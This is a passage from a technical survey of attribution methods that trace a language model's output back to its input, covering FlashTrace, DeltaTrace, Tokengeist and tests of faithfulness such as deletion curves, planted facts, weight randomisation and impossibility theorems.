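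On a machine with five A800 GPUs, FlashTrace explained 5,000 target tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest older method in the comparison took more than 38 minutes. The input was only 100 tokens long, and the advantage depends on having a long target. In a separate test on questions about 4,096-token texts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds per response and AttnLRP took 2.6, though FlashTrace had a much better deletion score (0.025, against 0.232).

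Pan and colleagues' comparison on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, doesn't support the claim in their conference abstract that even one hop substantially improves faithfulness. The deletion score was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. One likely reason is that the test ranks only prompt tokens, so credit that goes to the reasoning instead of the prompt affects the result only if it changes the order of those tokens.

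In some cases the order does change a lot. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that read images. Like CAGE, their method adds up all the paths through the reasoning. In one example, the model's reasoning relied on a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up every path. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such large changes occur.

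Pan and colleagues also describe two ways FlashTrace can fail. When the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little, it can leave important ones out of the top ranks. It can also give formatting and connecting words more credit than their meaning warrants. They advise treating the scores in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence lies.

### DeltaTrace: two runs and one backward pass

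FlashTrace's scores can't be negative, and they don't add up to a change in the response's log-probability. DeltaTrace, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, introduced in October, gives signed scores that do. It works in six steps:

1. Take a finished response and choose the prompt tokens to explain. The target is usually the whole response, including the reasoning.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and the response, and record the response's log-probability, F₁.
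3. Replace all the chosen prompt tokens with the token that normally marks the end of a text. Run the model on this baseline with the same response, and record F₀. The difference to explain is ΔF = F₁ − F₀.
4. For each operation in the model, compare the two runs and compute the secant slope, which is the change in the output divided by the change in the input.
5. Work backwards from the response's score, combining these slopes in the way that an ordinary backward pass combines gradients.
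6. Multiply the change in each number of a token's embedding by the slope that reaches it, and add up the results to get the token's score.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but masking the prompt is a large one. In the earlier example where either of two sources is enough, the answer's probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × min(x₁ + x₂, 1). With both sources present, the gradient is zero. But between the baseline and the real input, x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 2 while min(x₁ + x₂, 1) rises from 0 to 1, so the secant slope is 0.5. Using this slope in place of the gradient gives each source a score of 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores in this example, but it needs many backward passes.

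Some operations multiply two numbers that both change, such as an attention weight and a value. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace credits each number with its own change times the average of the other number. The weight is credited with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the value with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which add up to the full change of 1.6.

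Every rule preserves the total in this way, so the token scores add up to ΔF. The response's own tokens are the same in both runs, so they get no credit. The reviewer can also add up the scores for a sentence or a page. If ΔF is 6.0, for example, the sentence on page 12 might score 4.0, the misleading heading might score 2.5, and a line that made the wrong figure less likely might score −0.5.

Other ways of dividing ΔF would also satisfy completeness. As with AttnLRP, the scores depend on the order in which the model multiplies its numbers.

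#### How well it finds the evidence

Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare seven methods on 1,243 examples released by Pan and colleagues. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on competition maths, where it scored 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349 (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on the other three tasks, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight numbers by their keys.

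The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace. It replaces text with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, and it scores the same whole response that DeltaTrace explains.

A different measure, recall, is the share of the known evidence that appears among the highest-scored tokens. The budget is the share of the text that a method may select.

| Task | Budget | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
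|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, average of four tasks | 10% to 30% | 87.75% | 76.57% |
| Finding two keys | 10% | 67.24% | 46.32% |
| Finding four keys | 10% | 47.16% | 39.58% |
| Finding eight keys | 10% | 13.59% | 7.72% |

In variable tracking, the model follows a chain of assignments such as "A = 5, B = A" through irrelevant text. DeltaTrace did best on this task, and AttnLRP, with 78.95%, also beat FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences in 42 of 48 examples and DeltaTrace in 41.

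When the model had to find eight keys, even DeltaTrace found only 13.59% of the relevant tokens, and 14.63% on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. Selecting only 10% of the tokens may partly explain these low scores. If each key's sentence had 20 tokens, a 10% selection from a 1,024-token text could include at most 102 of the 160 relevant tokens, or 64%, but both scores are far below that. If an answer combines many facts, a reviewer who looks only at the top tenth of the tokens could miss most of the evidence.

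For 16 responses from Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and used at most 18.76 GB of memory, including the model. FlashTrace with one hop took 12.16 seconds and used at most 21.49 GB. Liang and colleagues ran a related test, which timed responses of increasing length, on one MetaX C550 processor.

Pan and colleagues built their test set from questions the model had answered correctly, but the reviewer wants to explain a wrong answer. When they repeated the HotpotQA deletion test without this restriction, FlashTrace still outperformed two older methods. Liang and colleagues don't report a separate result for wrong answers.

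### Tokengeist: tracing back through a conversation

In a conversation, whole earlier replies can absorb credit. Tang and colleagues give the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution gives the most credit to turn 27, a tool result that confirms the booking has been cancelled but doesn't mention insurance. In turn 24, the assistant had decided that the customer was eligible, based on a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance record that a tool returned in turn 9. It had found the record with a user ID from turn 3.

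Tokengeist, which Tang and colleagues released in July 2026, traces such a chain one turn at a time. It scores the sentences in all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and follows the top three turns. The trace stops at any turn the user or operator wrote. If the assistant wrote the turn, Tokengeist attributes it in the same way. If the turn is a tool result, Tokengeist moves to the assistant turn that called the tool and continues from there. It follows at most eight links in a row and later drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

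Tokengeist was tested on TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations with an average of 27 turns. Average source recall, the share of original sources that the trace reached, rose from 18% to 87% across four models, using average attention and AT2 to score the sentences. Following more turns increases recall, so the evaluation also used F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong links. With AT2 on Qwen2.5-7B, F1 rose from 19% to 63%. Tokengeist therefore found the original source of a statement more reliably than the links between that source and the reply.

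High recall doesn't show that the model used those sources. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, tracing still raised source recall from 40% to 77%, without any information from inside the model. Also, GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but small open models did the scoring. When two of the open models traced conversations they had written themselves, source recall with average attention rose from 31% to 89% for one and from 27% to 91% for the other. But this test covered only the few hundred cases in which the rewritten conversation still contained the whole chain of sources.

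Other language models produced the correct chains, and people checked only a sample and settled some disagreements. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reconstruction of where the information came from, which is useful for finding the turn where a wrong value entered a conversation. On one A100 graphics processor, tracing a phrase in TauBench took about 1.2 seconds with average attention and 70 seconds with ContextCite.

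### Larger models and longer runs

None of these tests used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind most commercial assistants. Those models are also harder to test because CAGE and AttriCoT need the text of the reasoning, and most of the other methods need values from inside the model.

The inputs were short too. Most of the retrieval tests for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace used texts of 1,024 tokens, and Pan and colleagues' longest faithfulness test used 4,096. An annual report of 25,000 words is at least six times as long as the longest of these. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces reasoning through attention weights, warns that these weights may become noisier in very long texts and suggests adapting the method for 16,000 to 24,000 tokens or more. Its method also assumes that the answer is in one identifiable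 place, which is often untrue of an agent that makes many tool calls.

Tang and colleagues didn't test agents with long-term memory or several agents working together. Their longest chain had 17 links. A method that gets each link right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 17 right only 17% of the time. For a long agent run, the reviewer should therefore test the links one at a time, by deleting the source at one end of the link and having the model rewrite the step at the other end.

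## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the model

The reviewer can't choose a method from published comparisons, because the methods rank differently from one model to the next. She should test a method on her own assistant before relying on it. About 200 past responses, including some wrong ones, are enough. She can adjust the method's settings on 100 of them and keep the other 100 for the test, since settings chosen on the test responses would make the method look better than it is.

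She first deletes the whole report and rescores each response. If a response's log-probability hardly changes, no ranking of the report's sentences can do well, so she replaces that response with another. She also rescores a few unchanged inputs several times. Graphics processors can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical text, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes, because the order of the additions varies, which changes the rounding. She should ignore any difference smaller than this variation.

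| Test | What she changes | What she measures | Pass mark for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Removes the highest-scored sources first, then adds them back first | Area under the curve of the reply's score | Beats the average random order on at least 75, in each direction |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Removes the top sources, then keeps only those | Fall in the reply's score | Bigger fall than random sources when removed, smaller when kept, on at least 75 |
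| Planted facts | Adds an invented fact to the report | Rank of the planted sentence | Ranks first on at least 95 |
| Randomised weights | Replaces the model's weights with random numbers | Rank correlation and top-10% overlap with the original scores | Mean correlation below 0.2 and overlap near chance |
| Rewording | Paraphrases the question or the report | Whether the top source stays the same | Same source on at least 80% of those where the reply's score barely changed |
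| Agreement | Runs a second method with the same settings | Overlap of the top sources | None; disagreements lead to more deletions |

These pass marks are suggestions, not published standards. A method that works no better than chance would beat the average random order on about 50 responses out of 100. It would do so on 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so 75 is very unlikely to be luck. A method that fails the deletion or planted-fact test shouldn't go into routine use. If a method fails only the rewording test, she can still use it to find the right page, but not to rank single words.

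### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose the wrong reply has a probability of 0.80 and five sources are eligible. Deleting the sentence on page 12 divides the probability by 4, deleting the heading "Results for 2024" divides it by 2, and deleting a table row divides it by 1.25. Deleting either of the other two sources, both sentences about staffing, has no effect. If the effects multiply, deleting all five lowers the probability to 0.08.

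A good method ranks the sources in the order just given. The random deletion order in the table is a staffing sentence, the table row, the other staffing sentence, the heading and the sentence on page 12.

| Sources deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking: probability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Good ranking: fall in log-probability | 0 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
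| Random order: probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Random order: fall in log-probability | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Each deletion covers one fifth of the horizontal axis. Joining the points with straight lines gives the area, in which the first and last heights count half:

good ranking: (0/2 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 2.30 + 2.30 + 2.30/2) / 5 = 1.84

random order: (0/2 + 0 + 0.22 + 0.22 + 0.92 + 2.30/2) / 5 = 0.50

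A single random order is a poor comparison because its area can be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.84. The area for the model's scores should instead be above 1.15, the average over all 120 possible orders. With more sources, she can estimate this average from a handful of random orders. Some papers, including *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, plot the probability that remains instead of the fall, so a lower area is better in those papers.

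An insertion curve starts without the five sources and adds them back, starting with the highest-scored. In this example it has the same area as the deletion curve. The two differ when sources interact. If either of two sentences is enough to support the reply, the deletion curve stays flat until both are gone, but the insertion curve jumps as soon as one comes back. If the model needs both, the deletion curve changes as soon as one is removed, while the insertion curve stays flat until both are back.

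Whether an attribution method passes can depend on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judge film reviews and measured how often its verdict flipped as they removed or restored words. Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random scores on deletion (0.169 versus 0.177, higher is better) but clearly better on insertion (0.128 versus 0.172, lower is better).

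The test also has to match the question that the method answers. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible sources, leave everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the method explained. In the earlier example, the sentence on page 12 had an ordinary score of 1.39 but a contrastive score of 0, because it made both "3" and "4" more likely. A contrastive method that ranked this sentence last would be right, but it would score poorly in a deletion test that measured the ordinary log-probability of "3".

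Deletion curves are least reliable at high removal levels, where little natural text is left. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), a study of models that process images, therefore evaluates its curves at 10%, 20% and 30% removal. The reviewer can do the same, and should also repeat the test using a different way of removing text than the attribution method uses.

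#### Good rankings with bad totals

A method can pass these tests even if its scores don't sum to the right total. Integrated Gradients had unreliable totals on the mixture-of-experts model, but its ranking still beat random on 91% of targets in Nguyen's deletion test and on 78% in the insertion test. Both tests altered 12 positions for each target and compared the result with five random orders.

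Targets with larger completeness errors had slightly worse rankings. The rank correlation between the error and the advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, which accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the variation. A large completeness error is therefore no reason to reject a method if the reviewer wants to know where to look, and it matters only if she reports shares of the total.

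Random order is also a weak baseline. This test included every earlier token, even the model's own words, and the words just before the target nearly always matter, so ranking the most recent words first might have done well too. When the sources are sentences from a report, a fairer baseline is to rank them by how many words each shares with the reply, since an attribution method that can't beat word matching isn't worth computing.

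### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These two measures use only the top k sources instead of the whole ranking. Comprehensiveness is another name for the top-k drop, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall in log-probability when the model sees only those sources:

sufficiency = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x with only the top k)

A low value is better, because it means the chosen sources nearly reproduce the original score without the others.

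In the five-source example, the best two sources are the sentence on page 12 and the heading. Removing them lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 2.08. Keeping only those two gives a probability of 0.64, so sufficiency is 0.22. If a method picked the two staffing sentences instead, comprehensiveness would be 0 and sufficiency would be 2.30. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes both measures for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

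An attribution method can score poorly on comprehensiveness because the model already knows the answer. In tests on biographies, Rezaee and colleagues found that removing the selected facts did limited damage whichever method had chosen them, because the models could write plausible text from memory. They also found that methods based on matching words did better when success was measured by text similarity. Shared wording raised the similarity whether or not the model had relied on those words.

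### When a test rewards the wrong thing

Removing whole tokens produces odd text, so Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, used softer versions of the two measures, called Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Huang and Chan describe how they work:

1. Scale the attribution scores to between 0 and 1.
2. For Soft-NS, the sufficiency measure, keep each token with a probability equal to its score and blank out the rest by setting their embeddings to zero. For Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness measure, keep each token with a probability of 1 minus its score.
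3. Compare the model's next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q) with the Hellinger distance, D = √(½ × Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.
4. Compare D with D₀, the distance when every token is blank. Soft-NS is (D₀ − D) / D₀, or zero if that is negative, and Soft-NC is D / D₀.

Soft-NS is meant to measure whether a method kept the right words, but it also tends to rise with the number of words kept. A method whose scores are higher overall keeps more words, and a fuller text gives predictions closer to the original whichever words it contains. On the film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, which was higher than Integrated Gradients (18 words, 0.089) and gradient length (21 words, 0.087).

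Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score s to a power α, chosen so that the average comes to π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose three words score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, an average of 0.42. If the target average π is 0.6, raising each score to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order stays the same, and any other method tested at π = 0.6 keeps as many words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each value, and use the area under the resulting curve.

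They applied the corrected measures to a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. On sufficiency, every method now beat random scores on average. On one model, random scores got 0.427 and the attribution methods got 0.459 to 0.505. On the other, random scores got 0.365 and the methods got 0.419 to 0.467. No method was clearly best.

The methods did less well on comprehensiveness. On one model, attention, ReAGent and Value Zeroing (which blanks one token's internal representation at a time) all scored slightly below random, which scored 0.779. The best score was 0.919, for Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients and attention. On the other model, Grad-ELLM scored 0.520, only just ahead of the next best method at 0.517, and random scored 0.499. Grad-ELLM also led on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where three gradient-based methods did slightly worse than random.

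Grad-ELLM had an advantage in these comparisons because Huang and Chan tuned the number of model layers it uses. For each dataset and model, they tried several settings and kept the one that did best on the same measures. That could easily account for a lead of 0.003. ReAGent ran in a reduced version to save time, so these results may understate its performance.

The attribution methods did better than chance only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the surrounding text to do the task or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction doesn't make the blanked inputs more natural.

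The same bias can affect the reviewer's sentence deletions, because she deletes more text at each step when the method favours long sentences. She should plot the curve against the number of words deleted, or compare it with the curve from deleting random sets of sentences of the same total length.

### Planting a fact where only one source can supply it

The reviewer can run deletion tests without knowing which part of the report an answer came from, but she can also set up a case where she does know. She invents a fact, such as "The Tarrow depot employed 418 people in 2025", inserts it at a random place in the report and asks how many people worked at the depot in 2025. If the assistant answers 418, the number must have come from the inserted sentence, so the method should rank that sentence first.

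*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same idea for tracing answers to training documents. It trains models on made-up facts that their original training data didn't contain, so only the documents that define a fact can be its source. The decisive evidence in these documents was in a few tokens, and averaging scores over the whole text diluted it. Using only the highest token scores reduced the problem. If a method gives the token "418" a high score but ranks its sentence low, the reviewer should check how she pools the token scores.

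She also has to ask the question with nothing planted. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated their citation experiment this way, the four words they would have planted still appeared in 60% to 74% of the new answers, because the model had written those words originally and wrote them again. Counting every reappearance as evidence of the plant's influence would have greatly overstated that influence.

Other tests rely on labels that show where the evidence is. Pramanik and colleagues used texts with the evidence in the second of two parts, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the tokens needed to answer correctly. However, the model under test may have used tokens other than the marked ones. There is much less doubt about which tokens the model used when the test relies on an invented number.

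Planted facts are easy to find, however, because a sentence about an unknown depot stands out and is the only one that matters to the answer. The reviewer should include harder cases, such as two sentences that both contain the number, or a correct figure under a heading for the wrong year. For each, she can predict which deletions will change the answer and check that the scores match her predictions.

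### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

If a method's scores explain the model, they should change when random weights replace the trained ones. The tester replaces the weights in steps, usually starting from the layers nearest the output, and recomputes the scores for the same input and target after each step. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for image models and found that people who judge explanations by eye can favour compelling pictures that hardly depend on the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a variant that shuffles the trained weights instead.

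*FedXCrop* (2026) tested attribution maps for a crop-disease model by randomizing its layers, starting with the last, and comparing the new maps with the originals. After the last layer was randomized, the correlation with the originals was only 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after a second group of layers was randomized too. SmoothGrad therefore partly failed the test, since much of its map reflected the look of the image instead of what the last layers had learned.

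Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers align, can be high even when the scores are in opposite order. For example, it is 0.96 for the scores 5, 6, 7 and 7, 6, 5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case in an image model, where one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation. Its rank correlation with the original turned negative, and the top 10% of the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. The reviewer should therefore use rank correlation and the overlap of the top scores.

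A method can fail this test because of how the test was set up. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that some methods seemed to fail because the testers had dropped the signs of the scores, or because of the task they chose. Passing is even weaker evidence, since a method that produced new random numbers each time would pass. Removal-based methods reliably passed in the experiments in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), so the reviewer can save this test for methods based on gradients, relevance or attention. Like those methods, the test needs access to the model's weights.

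She can also check her tests by running them on a randomised model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatically scored explanations of features inside language models did about as well for random models as for trained ones. If a method gets the same score on a randomised model as on the trained one, the test is measuring something about the text.

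### Rewording the input

An attribution shouldn't depend on whether the user asks "How much operating profit did the company make?" or "What was the company's operating profit?" The reviewer paraphrases the question, recomputes the log-probability of the original reply and runs the attribution method again. If the log-probability changes a lot, the wording affected the model and the scores should change too, so she counts only the cases where it stays about the same.

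*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) ran such a test on a system that traces failures in long conversations. Paraphrasing each user turn lowered the system's F1 score for finding the responsible turns from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, but its score for finding the exact text fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. A method can thus be stable at one level of detail and unstable at another, so the reviewer should test it with the sources she plans to use.

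Small changes to the model can also reorder the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, and added slight random noise to each copy's attention weights. The copies' token rankings had an average correlation of 0.637. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That share was 14.5% when the copies differed through fine-tuning, which is a much smaller change. Neighbouring words such as "very" and "good" carry overlapping information, so a reviewer shouldn't infer much from which of them scores higher.

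Stability doesn't show that the scores are right, either. A method that always chose the first sentence of the report would be perfectly stable.

### When two methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Many of these disagreements come from the methods' settings. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a definition of absence, a path and a way of altering the input.

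Some attribution methods explain different things. Nguyen points out that ContextCite attributes a finished response to the supplied text, while two common software packages, Inseq and Captum, usually attribute one next token to text that includes the model's own earlier words. If ContextCite points to page 12 and an Inseq map points to the words "operating profit was", both can be correct. The reviewer can learn from comparing them only if she gives them the same target and the same eligible sources.

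Sarpong and Commey's rule is slightly too strict, though, because a known difference between methods can be useful. As in the earlier two-source table, high Shapley values with leave-one-out scores near zero suggest that either source is enough on its own. The reviewer can confirm this by deleting both sources.

When two methods disagree, she can go through four steps:

1. Compare the two records and give both methods the same target, score, fixed text, sources and baseline.
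2. Run each again with more samples or more integration steps. If the disagreement disappears, it came from approximation error.
3. Delete each method's top source separately, then both together.
4. Keep the method whose scores better predicted the three results.

Suppose one method ranks the sentence on page 12 first and another ranks a table row first. If the log-probability drops by 1.39 when the sentence is deleted, 0.05 when the row is deleted and 1.44 when both are deleted, the first method was right. If the drops are instead 0.05, 0.05 and 1.44, the two sources duplicate each other and each method identified one of them.

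Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are accurate when they share a flaw. For example, leave-one-out and gradient times input both miss duplicate sources, so they could agree perfectly on scores that are wrong.

### Faithful scores need valid interventions

All the tests that remove text share the problem that Sun warned about: the model may be reacting to unfamiliar input as well as to the missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report that the company Guide Labs published in August, make this part of their definition of faithfulness. Attribution scores are faithful, for a given model, set of interventions and tolerance ξ, if they meet two conditions:

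- **Agreement:** the scores predict what each intervention will do, so that |actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

Under this definition, whether scores are faithful depends on which interventions are tested. In the earlier example with two duplicate sources, Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 0.4. Removing both lowers the answer's probability by 0.8, as the scores predict. Removing only one does not change the probability, so the prediction is off by 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scores are faithful for removing the pair but not for removing either source alone.

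Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary language models can't guarantee validity. These models are trained to continue complete text, so they never learn what a blank embedding means. Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling-8B to fill in text where a mask token hid anywhere from none to all of the words. The model learned to treat the mask as missing information, so replacing a word with the mask is a valid intervention. Madsen and colleagues use the same mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

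They also argue for building models this way because two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same answer, so an explanation worked out afterwards may depend on which model training happened to produce. A baseline fixed before training at least stays the same from one model to the next. The approach reduces capability somewhat. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

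A trained mask makes it possible to test the scores fairly, but it doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Nguyen, who helped develop Steerling-8B, found that the sum of the model's Integrated Gradients scores differed from the total change by 18% after 256 steps on the base version, and by 13% after 2,048 steps on the version trained to follow instructions. Those runs used an all-zero baseline instead of the mask, so they don't show how well the mask would work. Even with the mask as the baseline, Integrated Gradients uses mixtures of a word and the mask, which the model never saw in training.

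The reviewer usually can't retrain her company's assistant from scratch. If it runs on an open model, the company could fine-tune it on partly masked text, although Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees. Otherwise, deleting whole sentences comes closest to a valid intervention, because the model was trained on many documents that lack any given sentence. When her tests conflict, she should give those deletions more weight than tests that mask single tokens.

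## What attributions can and cannot show about a model's reasons

Suppose the reviewer's method has passed her tests and gives its highest scores to the sentence on page 12 and the heading "Results for 2024". She sends her manager a heatmap of the report, with darker shading behind the higher-scored text. He writes in the incident log: "The assistant misread the heading and took the 2024 figure. It will do this with any report laid out this way."

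His entry runs together four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The text influenced the output | The heading made "3" more likely | Delete the heading and rescore the reply |
| A particular change would have a particular effect | With "Results for 2025", the assistant would answer 4.1 million | Make that change and generate new answers |
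| The model followed a particular line of reasoning | It matched the year in the heading to the year in the sentence | Changes whose results would differ under rival explanations |
| The model would do the same elsewhere | It makes this mistake with other reports | The same test on other reports |

A leave-one-out score measures influence, because the reviewer got it by deleting the text. A score from gradients or attention is only an estimate, so she should delete the heading once to confirm it. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe gradient scores as associations relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A prompt is easy to change, so she can usually measure the causal effect on the model directly.

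She can't predict what a different heading would do just from knowing that this one had influence. In the earlier example, deleting the heading made "4" more likely than "3". Changing it to "Results for 2025" might make "4" even more likely, or it might have no effect if the model reacts the same way to any heading with a year in it.

The same change also helps test the line of reasoning. If the assistant matches the heading's year to the years in the sentence, it should switch to 4.1 million when the heading says 2025. If a heading with any year makes it pick the last figure in the next sentence, it should still answer 3.6 million. She can then reverse the order of the two figures to test the second explanation again. Each result can rule out an explanation, but one she hasn't thought of may fit all the results.

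### What a user can infer from the scores alone

It would be convenient if the scores predicted the effects of changes that nobody had tried. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large group of methods they need not. This is the theorem that Nguyen cites, and it concerns methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** as before, the scores add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the real input.
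- **Linear:** if the model only adds up separate functions of its features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose a bank's customer wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of a loan. The null hypothesis is that the model's output rises with income near her actual income, and the alternative is that it falls. She may use any rule to turn the attribution scores into an answer. The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues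 calculate both for the model on which the rule does worst.

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin has a specificity of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5. Someone who always answers "rises" has 1 and 0. For any form of guessing, the two add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the real input is 1, and two models both output 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the real input. The first model rises in a straight line and reaches 0.98 at an input of 1.1. The second climbs to 0.95 at 0.9, then falls to 0.9 at 1 and 0.85 at 1.1. Completeness requires a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both models, so no rule can use the score to tell which model is rising at the real input and which is falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

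The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its real value, with some of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the real input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and these methods describe linear models correctly.

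The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility*, the source of the DistilBERT test in the previous section, wrongly describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

#### How far the theorem reaches

A reviewer has one trained model, and training may have made it better behaved than the worst possible model. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't rule this out, but they offer two pieces of evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

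One calculation covers a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the chosen input and baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the model's slope at least 25% of the time.

The other is an experiment with small neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The researchers varied one feature at a time to see how each network behaved, then tried to predict this behavior from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

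None of these networks was a language model. Integrated Gradients beat random order in Nguyen's deletion tests on one of them, but those tests don't show whether the scores predict the effect of other changes, such as replacing the year in a heading.

A second reply is that the theorem doesn't cover some methods. The gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but deleting a sentence is not a small change. Leave-one-out isn't complete either, as the example of two duplicate sources showed. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous features, and say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values computed from deletions. But these Shapley values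 have a similar weakness, since they were identical in all three cases of the two-source table.

An explanation method that falls outside the theorem may still tell the user nothing about the model's other predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of one prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone does not. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because for any finite list of other inputs, one can bend the function in a tiny region around the explained input until it has the required gradient, without changing its output on any input in the list. Gradients become informative if something limits how fast they can change. Likewise, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative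 if the depth is limited.

Günther and colleagues prove this only for tabular data, but it gives the reviewer good reason to be careful about other cases, since she has no proof that her assistant behaves smoothly from one report to the next. Their result also covers a single altered input that produces a different answer. If the model can be any continuous function, that input alone gives no information about how the model responds to other inputs.

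#### Asking the model the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs that answer it. Suppose she wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature within a distance δ, and only cares about effects of at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, n random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability

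sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

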